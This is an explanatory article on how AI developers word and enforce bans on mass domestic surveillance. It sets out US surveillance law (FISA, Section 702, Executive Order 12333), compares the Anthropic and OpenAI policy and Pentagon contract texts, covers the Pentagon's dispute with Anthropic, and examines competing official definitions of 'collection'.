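# How an AI developer can write and enforce a ban on mass domestic surveillance when the law's own terms are disputed

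## What is a ban on mass domestic surveillance, and which laws does it lean on?

A ban on mass domestic surveillance is an AI developer's rule that customers, including government agencies, may not use its model to watch a country's own population on a large scale. Whether a request breaks the rule can depend on what "surveillance" means. Suppose an intelligence agency has spent the past year intercepting email from the accounts of foreigners abroad, some of whom exchanged messages with people in the United States. An analyst at the agency gives the emails to a language model and asks for a summary of what the Americans said.

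In ordinary speech, a government agency that goes through Americans' private mail without telling them and without a warrant is conducting surveillance. Privacy campaigners talk about such programmes in the same way. Hajar Hammado, an adviser at the campaign group Demand Progress, spoke of "federal mass surveillance powers" in the group's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a press release about a letter that 26 other groups signed. Goitein (2026) wrote in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law had let the government "spy on Americans".

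The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), however, defines "electronic surveillance" in four ways, all of which depend on a device that acquires information (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). One covers the contents of messages to or from a known US person in the country whom the government is deliberately targeting. Another covers messages that travel by wire to or from anyone in the country, if they are acquired there without any party's consent. The other two cover radio messages between people in the country and monitoring with other kinds of devices. The part of the act most relevant here uses the same definition. On this reading, any surveillance by the agency took place on the day it intercepted the email, and a summary made months later isn't surveillance because it acquires nothing.

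The intelligence agencies reason the same way about searches of stored messages. Their public guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, says that searches "do not produce or collect new intelligence". Other rules still govern what the analyst may do with the stored messages, and lawyers dispute whether searching them for information about an American is a new search under the Constitution. But if a developer's rule forbids "surveillance" without being more specific, its text doesn't settle whether the summary is allowed.

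### Policy, contract and safeguard

A developer can write the ban into its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy covers all customers by default, but the developer can change it without anyone else's agreement, and a contract can alter it for a single customer.

A contract clause binds the developer and the agency that signed it, and neither can change it alone, though outsiders may never see the wording. If the developer finds out that the agency has broken the clause, it may be able to suspend the service or go to court.

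A developer can build technical safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, running a second program that scans requests and blocks some of them, or limiting the tools and data that an account can reach. These safeguards act at the moment of the request and don't require a lawyer, but they can respond only to what passes through the system. In the example, a request to summarise a pile of emails looks much like ordinary office work, and any court order behind the emails is outside the system.

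Some developers' wordings tie the ban to surveillance statutes by name. What those bans forbid then depends partly on what the statutes mean.

### The legal map

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for a warrant. In a criminal case, police generally need a warrant to read a suspect's email. The law is less settled for foreign intelligence. Jaycox (2021) studied executive-branch surveillance powers and left to later research the question of whether the amendment has a foreign intelligence exception.

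Congress passed FISA in 1978 to give such surveillance a statutory framework, and created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) to hear the government's applications. Under Title I, the government needs an individual order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must name or describe the target, give sworn facts, and say what information the government wants and for how long. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the account or line to be monitored. Narrow exceptions include emergencies and channels that only foreign powers use.

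These orders can reach Americans, but few people are subject to them. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates 606 targets in 2025 across all the FISA provisions that require probable cause, including 49 US persons. The court sometimes refuses applications, as in January 2025, when it turned down an FBI application involving a classified technique because the government had not shown probable cause for each place it wanted to monitor.

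Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for an individual court order to surveil foreigners abroad who use American communications services. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers much of what FISA leaves out. NSA's *Executive Order 12333* describes the order as the "foundational authority" for the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Under the order, the NSA mainly collects messages between foreigners that travel wholly outside the United States, though it acknowledges that it could also collect messages between someone abroad and someone inside the country. The Attorney General approves the order's procedures for handling information about US persons. But the watchdog group POGO objects in its *Executive Order 12333*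 that, unlike FISA, the order requires neither court authorisation nor probable cause. The analyst's store of email could therefore contain Americans' messages that were collected without a judge's involvement, and a ban that mentioned only FISA would not cover it.

### How Section 702 works, step by step

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The terms in those orders still govern the collection.

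The process starts each year when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court a certification describing the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want to collect. The four current kinds concern foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and international drug trafficking. Each certification comes with three sets of procedures for choosing targets, handling information about US persons, and searching what the agencies have collected, respectively.

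The court then checks the package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and reviews how well the agencies followed earlier procedures. It does not approve individual targets. In February 2025 it rejected the first version of the drugs certification. The judge found the package generally lawful but wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to state FISA's stricter test for Americans. Under that test, information about a US person counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to a purpose such as national defence, not merely related to it. The agencies amended the text and the court approved it in April.

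The agencies choose the targets. A target must be a non-US person, reasonably believed to be outside the United States, whom analysts expect to possess, receive or communicate intelligence of a certified kind. Three NSA analysts review each proposal. If it passes, the agency "tasks" the target's selectors, such as an email address or phone number. The law also forbids reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner as a pretext for surveilling someone inside the country.

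The terms "US person" and "target" both need care. A US person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States, or an unincorporated association with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. A foreign student in Ohio is usually not a US person, but the government still cannot target the student there under Section 702, which excludes everyone in the country. ODNI notes that FISA's section on public statistics uses a narrower definition of "US person", limited to individuals. A target can be a single person, a group or a foreign power, so 349,823 targets is not a count of individual people. ODNI holds that the programme "does not permit bulk collection" because each selector needs its own decision. This can be reconciled with the campaigners' term "mass surveillance", because ODNI's phrase describes how the agencies pick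 targets and does not measure how many other people's messages they collect along with the targets' own.

The government then sends written directives to electronic communication service providers, the companies that carry or store messages, requiring them to hand over the target's communications. A provider can challenge a directive in the FISA court. Only the NSA and FBI collect data under Section 702, though the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center receive some of it. The FBI had access to data from about 3% of targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

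Minimisation begins once an agency has the data. It consists mostly of limits on who may see information about US persons, how long the agency may keep it, and whom the agency may tell, though agencies must also delete unreviewed data after a set period. Data that have not yet been through this process are called "unminimised", but official sources define the term differently. ODNI applies it to data until someone has determined whether they contain foreign intelligence or whether the agency may otherwise keep them. PCLOB applies it to information not yet incorporated into finished intelligence reports. An email that an analyst has judged relevant but not yet written up would be minimised under ODNI's definition and unminimised under PCLOB's. A developer that barred its model from "unminimised data" would have to say which definition it meant.

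Analysts search the store using a name, a phone number or another term. Each query has to meet three conditions. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find some, and design the query to avoid pulling up other material unnecessarily. The NSA also requires its lawyers and compliance staff to approve terms associated with a US person before anyone uses them to search the contents of messages. If the request for a summary of what the Americans said counted as a query, it would probably fail the third condition as worded, because it covers everything they said.

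The last step is sharing, or dissemination. An analyst writes a report and normally "masks" each American's name by replacing it with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1". A recipient who shows a need to know can ask for the name. The NSA unmasked 24,487 identities at other agencies' request in 2025, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign hackers and US infrastructure. The procedures also let agencies pass on evidence of a crime.

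A language model could help at nearly every step, but only some tasks would expose it to Americans' messages.

| Step | What a model could do | Would it see Americans' messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Draft documents and assemble supporting facts | No |
| Court review | Summarise compliance reports | Rarely |
| Choice of targets | Research who uses an address, and from where | Possibly, while ruling Americans out |
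| Compelled help | Translate or transcribe messages as they arrive | Yes |
| Minimisation | Flag passages that identify a US person | Yes |
| Querying | Suggest search terms, then rank or summarise results | Yes |
| Sharing | Draft the report and mask names | Yes |

The NSA already combines machine learning with human review when it audits queries, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. A rule that kept a model away from all Americans' messages would stop it from summarizing them for an analyst, but it would also prevent the model from masking names or catching improper searches.

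### Who watches the programme

Apart from the agencies' own compliance staff, four overseers are relevant here. They check whether the agencies follow the law and the approved procedures, but it isn't their job to enforce a developer's terms.

The Chief Justice designates eleven federal district judges to serve on the FISA court. The court reviews the yearly package, receives a report of every compliance incident the government identifies, and can limit or end the government's use of the authority. It hears mainly from the government, but since 2024 it has had to appoint at least one outside expert, an *amicus curiae*, to take part in each annual review.

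The Justice Department does the closest checking. It reviews every targeting decision and every query that uses a US person's details, and it、with ODNI, visits each agency that holds unminimised data at least every two months. PCLOB reports that the NSA complied with its targeting procedures at a rate of at least 99.82% from June 2021 to November 2024. This rate compares the number of errors with the number of selectors under collection, so it doesn't measure how many Americans' messages are collected when analysts follow the rules.

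Congress gets regular reports on the programme, including every instance of non-compliance. Some members and staff may attend FISA court proceedings, although current procedures limit this. Congress's strongest means of control is the expiry date it has written into the law each time, which forces a new vote.

The oversight board is an independent agency that studies how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. It has published reports on Section 702 in 2014, 2023 and 2026. In the latest, the board's staff conclude that the country is safer with the programme than without it and that the 2024 reforms appear to be working. But the report lists only one board member, and no board with a quorum voted on it. Critics say the board was unable to do more. A *Reason* article, excerpted in EPIC's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026),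 said the board was "effectively gutted" in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office.

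## What have AI developers written into their policies and contracts?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both say they will not let the US government use their models for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic publishes a list of forbidden practices and negotiates exceptions with government customers, while OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for anything lawful and then added a ban that refers to surveillance law.

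### Anthropic's published rules

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. Its main rule on surveillance is that customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". The rule covers monitoring of someone's location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, whether live or "through analysis of previously collected data". Anthropic's examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management.

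Anthropic's policy also contains several narrower bans. Customers may not build or improve tools designed for prohibited surveillance, and they may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. Another ban, on compiling dossiers and unmasking anonymous people, applies when the customer's aim is to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic forbids customers to build profiles of people from several sources and pass them on without those people's knowledge and agreement, but only where the profiles further some other prohibited use.

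Customers may still track people who have agreed to it, such as when a bank screens an account for fraud. They may also analyse aggregated or anonymised data, moderate content, do journalism, or do authorised security research, as long as none of this serves a prohibited purpose.

These rules don't use the words "mass" or "domestic". Tracking even one person breaks the main rule, whatever country that person lives in. Anthropic describes its position more narrowly in public statements. *The Situation* (Wittes, 2026), a column in the legal publication Lawfare, quotes a court complaint in which the company says its policy opposes "surveillance of Americans en masse". An agency that relied only on the public statements would expect much more freedom than the published policy allows.

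Anthropic has revised the policy twice since the summer of 2025. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic replaced a set of law enforcement exceptions with simpler wording and said that what it allowed had not changed. Anthropic says in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the latest revision also mostly clarifies existing rules, and that it draws on new patterns of surveillance misuse the company saw over the past year. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for software teams, Cornelißen (2026) describes the phrase about previously collected data as newly stressed, and points out that someone who goes through old logs or chats to track individuals breaks the rule just as someone who tracks them in real time does.

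The enforcement language changed more clearly. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the two versions. Under the September 2025 text, Anthropic could restrict or end a customer's access if it learned of a violation. Now it can do so if it suspects one, and it can also start with a warning. Being able to act on suspicion could matter a lot with an intelligence agency, because a developer that can't see what happens to a model's output will suspect violations far more often than it can prove them. But this helps only if the agency's own contract keeps the suspicion standard.

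### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's usage policy is only a default for governments. The company may sign contracts that fit the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The published policy is therefore a poor guide to what any particular agency may do. For instance, it prohibits battlefield management, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said publicly that the Pentagon uses Claude for operational planning.

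In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described an early set of exceptions, which let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity. It also announced that two Claude models were available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service.

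The analyst who asks for a summary of intercepted emails could reasonably argue that that exception covers the request, since the agency gathered the emails as foreign intelligence. Anthropic added that all its other restrictions remained, and gave disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations as examples. Surveillance isn't among those examples, so the announcement leaves open whether the ban on tracking still protected an American whose emails turned up in a foreign intelligence file.

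Law enforcement agencies did not get the same latitude, and by September 2025 some officials were complaining. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cites two senior officials who said Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The officials worried that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, for political reasons, and used vague terms so that it could interpret them broadly. One saw the policy as a moral judgment on how these agencies do their jobs. Anthropic declined to comment.

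Albergotti agreed that the company had not defined "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seemed to allow monitoring that the law authorises. Anthropic's current list of practices addresses part of the complaint, because customers can see which kinds of monitoring the company means. The list still doesn't define "target", "track" or "monitoring", and intelligence lawyers already use "target" in a technical sense.

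### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a memo signed on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

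Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was the first model on the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

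In the talks that followed, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise explicitly not to collect Americans' public information in bulk, including data bought from brokers. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that the Pentagon refused. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term.

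Amodei rejected the demand a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and force it to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

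The Pentagon said on 27 February that it would blacklist Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The government had based its two designations of Anthropic on separate laws, and the courts have so far split on them. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold the other, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority held that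 the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems, or in those systems as contractors worked on them, was a national security risk covered by the law. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it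 would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### OpenAI's contract and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. When it handles private information in intelligence work, it must follow the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives. The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

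This wording restricts less than it first appears to. Nearly all government monitoring operates under some rule, so very little of it is "unconstrained". "Private information" arguably excludes any information that is for sale. A lawyer could read the closing words either as a reminder that the named laws also apply or as permission for whatever monitoring those laws allow.

After heavy criticism over these gaps, OpenAI published two additional sentences on 2 March. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws, including the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. In the second, the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal information.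 The new list of laws omits Executive Order 12333, but the word "including" leaves the list open, and the February clause still names the order.

The additions improve on the February text because they no longer depend on the word "unconstrained" and they explicitly address purchased data. But "intentionally" may leave room for collecting Americans' messages as a by-product of watching foreigners, and the contract as published does not define "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that the Pentagon probably wouldn't regard it as surveillance if a model built dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral source, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point is consistent with the statutory definition of electronic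 surveillance, which depends on a device acquiring information.

Much of the contract is still secret. OpenAI says the Pentagon has "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. That promise is not in the quoted contract language, and Carson doubted it was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle such questions only by releasing the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told one critic that she did not feel obliged to share its language. The two sides had not yet formally signed the March additions when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* first reported them.

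OpenAI replies that the contract's wording is only one layer of protection. It runs the models in its own cloud deployment, keeps control of its safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws as they stood at signing, even if Congress later loosens them, and that OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

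Less is public about the terms of the other large suppliers. Google's Gemini has powered GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for ordinary staff, since December 2025 (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. In February 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for unclassified Pentagon work. A senior official claimed that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work.

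Since Hegseth's deadline in early July, any Pentagon contract for AI services, whether with Google, xAI, Microsoft or a smaller firm, should include the "any lawful use" term. A supplier can still ask for further limits. OpenAI accepted the term and got a surveillance clause added, so the term alone doesn't show which limits a company has won.

### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic control. Congress writes surveillance law, judges interpret it, and voters can remove the people who wrote it. Congress has voted for Section 702 several times, after long public arguments about its effect on Americans. On this view, if a supplier can forbid the use of Section 702, a few unelected executives can overrule elected representatives. Officials told Axios that national security should be a matter for the department, which follows laws and regulations, and that a private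 company should not dictate to it.

One senior official also objected on practical grounds, arguing that Anthropic's two bans leave a lot of grey area and that the Pentagon can't run its operations by negotiating individual uses or discovering that Claude has unexpectedly blocked one. Albergotti draws a comparison with Excel, which an agency can buy without worrying about whether it may use it to keep track of weapons or pencils. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the September ruling as support for this view, reading it to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

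Amodei accepts part of the argument. In his statement of 26 February, he concedes that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it may choose contractors who share its vision. He also offers to help with an orderly move to another provider.

The case for the supplier is that refusing to sell something is different from governing. Wittes, who supports Anthropic's lawsuit, argues that a company may decide which uses of its product it will allow, and that a government that dislikes the limits can buy a different product. He argues that the government may not try to destroy the company for refusing. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply-chain label, although it was taking on the work Anthropic had lost.

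Amodei also argues that the law has gaps. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", for everyone at once. So a use can be lawful because Congress has not yet considered it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, answered that the department "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance", which doesn't address Amodei's concern about lawful surveillance.

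A defender of the Pentagon could reply that Congress, not companies, should fill gaps in the law. That is a good reason for Congress to act but a weaker reason to make a company help in the meantime, because a supplier's rule binds only users of its product and leaves an agency free to do the work another way.

How free the agency is depends on which other suppliers it can use. In 2025, officials told Albergotti that Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. In February 2026, an official conceded to Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. While that was true, a refusal from Anthropic came fairly close to a veto. It became less like a veto once OpenAI agreed to work on classified networks. If every capable supplier adopted the same ban, the Pentagon's complaint would regain much of its force.

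The harder disagreement is over limits in a contract already in force. A developer can enforce a ban only if it keeps some control over the model, through filters, updates or the power to suspend service. The appeals court majority treated that kind of control as a security risk. Its reasoning could extend to any supplier that keeps control of its safeguards. OpenAI says it does, but the Pentagon knew this when it signed OpenAI's contract.

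Vague terms weaken the supplier's position, because officials have reason to fear an unpredictable veto if the supplier can decide afterwards what "mass surveillance" covers. Wittes, who sides with Anthropic, makes the same point, noting that the phrase is "not a term of art in American surveillance law". Using cameras at the Pentagon's doors to match every visitor's face against images of known terrorists is a legal form of mass surveillance, and so is filming road traffic from aircraft. A ban that covered both would be too broad, but a ban on only unlawful surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's own standard.

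Wittes's proposed fix would ban the covert, bulk acquisition of data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or other legal process. The ban would cover satellite images and stolen databases as well as messages, and would apply even where the acquisition was legal. It would not cover analysis, so Claude could process data it could not have helped to gather, and the analyst could have the emails summarised. Anthropic's published policy, by contrast, expressly includes the analysis of data already collected.

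### The texts taken apart

The wordings differ in several ways, so the table compares them part by part. It covers Hegseth's standard, OpenAI's two clauses, and Anthropic's main rule on tracking, along with its related bans.

| Part | "Any lawful use" | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Anyone who submits inputs |
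| Forbidden act | Whatever the law forbids | "Unconstrained monitoring" | Domestic surveillance, tracking, monitoring | Targeting or tracking by monitoring; also scoring, some dossiers, building tools |
| People protected | Those whom the law protects | US persons | US persons and nationals | Any person |
| Data | Any | Private information | Any, including purchased personal data | Location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications, associations |
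| State of mind | Depends on the law | None stated | "Intentionally", "deliberate" | None for tracking; a harmful purpose for dossiers |
| Legal reference | All applicable law | Named laws, an executive order and directives | Applicable laws, three of them named | None in the tracking rule |
| Exceptions | None needed | Arguably, whatever the named authorities allow | None listed | Consent, aggregated data, journalism and others; tailored contracts |

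None of the four texts specifies a number of people or uses the word "mass", though both companies' public promises use that word. Read literally, OpenAI's March clause would protect even a single American from deliberate monitoring, which is stricter than the company's stated red line against mass domestic surveillance. But the clause's references to intention and existing law narrow that protection. How much it forbids depends on whether "consistent with applicable laws" defines what the ban covers or only accompanies the ban. If it defines the ban, an agency with a legal basis for its programme can argue that the programme isn't "domestic surveillance", and the clause adds little to "all lawful purposes".

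Anthropic's rule avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on surveillance law. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that the company can write a different rule for any government customer, and the public may never see that rule.

### Five wordings to test

Each real text mixes several of these choices. Five shorter wordings make it easier to see what each choice does when it meets a disputed case:

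1. Lawful-use standard: the customer may use the model for any purpose that the law permits.
2. Law-anchored ban: consistent with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other applicable laws, the customer may not intentionally use the model for domestic surveillance of US persons.
3. Listed-practices ban: the customer may not use the model to track, monitor, profile or score people without their consent, unless its contract makes an exception.
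4. Function-based ban: the customer may not use the model to find, link or infer information about many identifiable people in the United States, whatever the source of the data or its legal label.
5. Authorisation-based ban: the customer may use the model to work on an identifiable person in the United States only under a court order, or an equivalent, that names that person.

The lawful-use standard restates Hegseth's memo. The law-anchored ban is a shortened version of OpenAI's March clause that leaves out the sentence on purchased data, and the listed-practices ban is a shortened version of Anthropic's policy.

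The function-based and authorisation-based bans were invented for this test, not taken from a developer's policy or contract. The function-based ban turns Amodei's worry about assembling scattered records into a rule about what the model does. The authorisation-based ban takes the individual court order that FISA requires for targets inside the country and applies it to work on any data, including data an agency already holds. Both bans contain imprecise wording. The first needs a number for "many", and the second needs someone to decide what counts as "an equivalent" of a court order.

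## When does information count as collected?

An agency can record a phone call, turn it into text and file it under the speaker's name before any employee listens to it. US intelligence rules differ on which of those steps counts as collecting the call. An agency may read an AI developer's ban on "collecting" Americans' data in its own technical sense. OpenAI's contract refers to the Pentagon's directives, and the Pentagon has defined "collection" more than once.

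Executive Order 12333 uses the word "collection" repeatedly without defining it, and leaves each agency to write its own procedures. *Gathering Intelligence* (Lee, Perlin and Schottenfeld, 2019) compared these procedures and found that the word's meaning varied between agencies and over time.

### Three official definitions

The Department of Defense issued the oldest of the three definitions in December 1982, in Regulation 5240.1-R. Information counted as collected "only when it has been received for use by an employee" in the course of official duties. If a source volunteered a box of papers, they counted as collected when an employee officially accepted them. Electronic data counted only after it had been processed into intelligible form, so stored signals that had not been decoded did not count.

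The regulation does not make clear whether being in intelligible form is enough by itself for data to count as collected. Lee and colleagues read it as also requiring someone to accept the data for use. On that reading, a transcript that no employee has received would not count as collected.

A Defense Intelligence Agency handbook, part of which The Intercept (2014) published, warned the department's own staff about the term. It contrasted the regulation with an Army dictionary that defined collection as gathering information, and called the regulation's version "gathering, plus".

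In August 2016 the Defense Department moved the start of collection to an earlier point. Under Manual 5240.01, information counts as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The CIA adopted almost the same definition in 2017.

The NSA has a separate rulebook, United States Signals Intelligence Directive 18 (USSID 18). In the 2011 text, the NSA defines collection as intentionally tasking or selecting identified private communications for processing meant to produce a report or a file record. Selecting means putting a phone number, email address or similar term into a computer's scan list to pick out messages of interest. The NSA blacked out part of that definition before releasing it.

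| Document | When collection begins | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 5240.1-R (1982) | An employee receives the information for use; electronic data must also be intelligible | Undecoded signals; volunteered material that nobody has accepted |
| Manual 5240.01 (2016) | The agency receives the information | Data passing momentarily through its computers; web pages that staff view but don't copy or use; other intelligence agencies' reports; data it holds for another agency and can't use for intelligence |
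| USSID 18 (2011 text) | The NSA tasks or selects particular communications | Communications that the NSA takes in but does not select |

USSID 18 has separate terms for the stages before collection. "Electronic surveillance" means acquiring a private communication electronically without the consent of any participant. "Interception" means acquiring it and processing the contents into intelligible form. So the NSA could carry out electronic surveillance of a call, then intercept it, and still not have collected it. A ban on "surveillance" would therefore apply earlier than a ban on "collection", even if both bans used USSID 18's definitions.

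Under the NSA's definition, collection can begin before anyone reads the data, although Lee and colleagues conclude that the NSA appears to require a reader. A computer can match a phone number against a stream of traffic without anyone reading it, and an analyst can task an email address before the first message arrives. The 1982 regulation comes closest to requiring a reader, but it only requires an employee to receive the information for use.

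### Which definition applies now?

The NSA's written policy now requires it to follow the 2016 manual. Policy 12-3 (NSA, 2022) applies the manual, together with either FISA or a special annex on signals intelligence, to all the agency's signals intelligence that affects privacy protected by the Fourth Amendment. *Annex A to Policy 12-3/Annotated DoDM 5240.01* (NSA, 2022) reproduces the manual in full, replacing general references to defence intelligence agencies with the NSA's name.

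Kris (2021) reported in *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* that USSID 18 was still in force but ranked below the annex, and that the NSA was revising it. By June 2023 the NSA (2023) was citing the directive under a new title, so the 2011 definitions may be out of date. It is unclear whether the NSA changed them in 2025 or 2026, and a developer would need to ask for the current text before relying on them.

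The NSA doesn't always follow USSID 18's 2011 definition of collection in its own writing. Its 2023 policy tells staff to consider filtering out irrelevant information "as soon as practicable after collection". Under the 2011 definition, messages count as collected once the NSA picks them out as relevant, so much of the filtering would come before collection. The 2023 policy makes more sense if collection means taking the data in.

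FISA mostly avoids the problem by regulating "acquisition", but Congress didn't define that word either. At a 2014 hearing of the oversight board, Rajesh De, then a senior government lawyer, said acquisition and collection were the same thing "for these purposes". He also rejected the theory that data doesn't count as collected when the government receives it. Lee and colleagues think his answer covered only the NSA's use of the terms under Section 702. They also cite the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, which treats collection, interception, acquisition, gathering and obtaining as synonyms.

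If De was right, an email obtained under Section 702 has been both acquired and collected before anyone opens it. There is more room for argument about data gathered under Executive Order 12333, where the agencies' own manuals define collection. One of those manuals, the Department of Defense's signals annex, *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and staff refer questions about its meaning to the NSA's general counsel. If a developer's contract uses "collection" without defining it, the customer's lawyers could argue for the customer's own definition.

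### Clapper's answer to the Senate

In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. The NSA was taking in Americans' phone records in bulk at the time, which the public learned that June when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents.

In a television interview days after the leaks began, Clapper compared the government's data to a huge electronic library. To him, the government collected an American's data only by "taking the books off the shelf, opening it up and reading it". He attributed the disagreement to "honest differences on the semantics".

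*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the testimony to show how far official terms can depart from ordinary ones. Someone who took "collect" in its usual sense would have concluded from Clapper's answer that the NSA didn't have the records, but in Clapper's sense, the NSA could have had all of them as long as nobody had looked at them.

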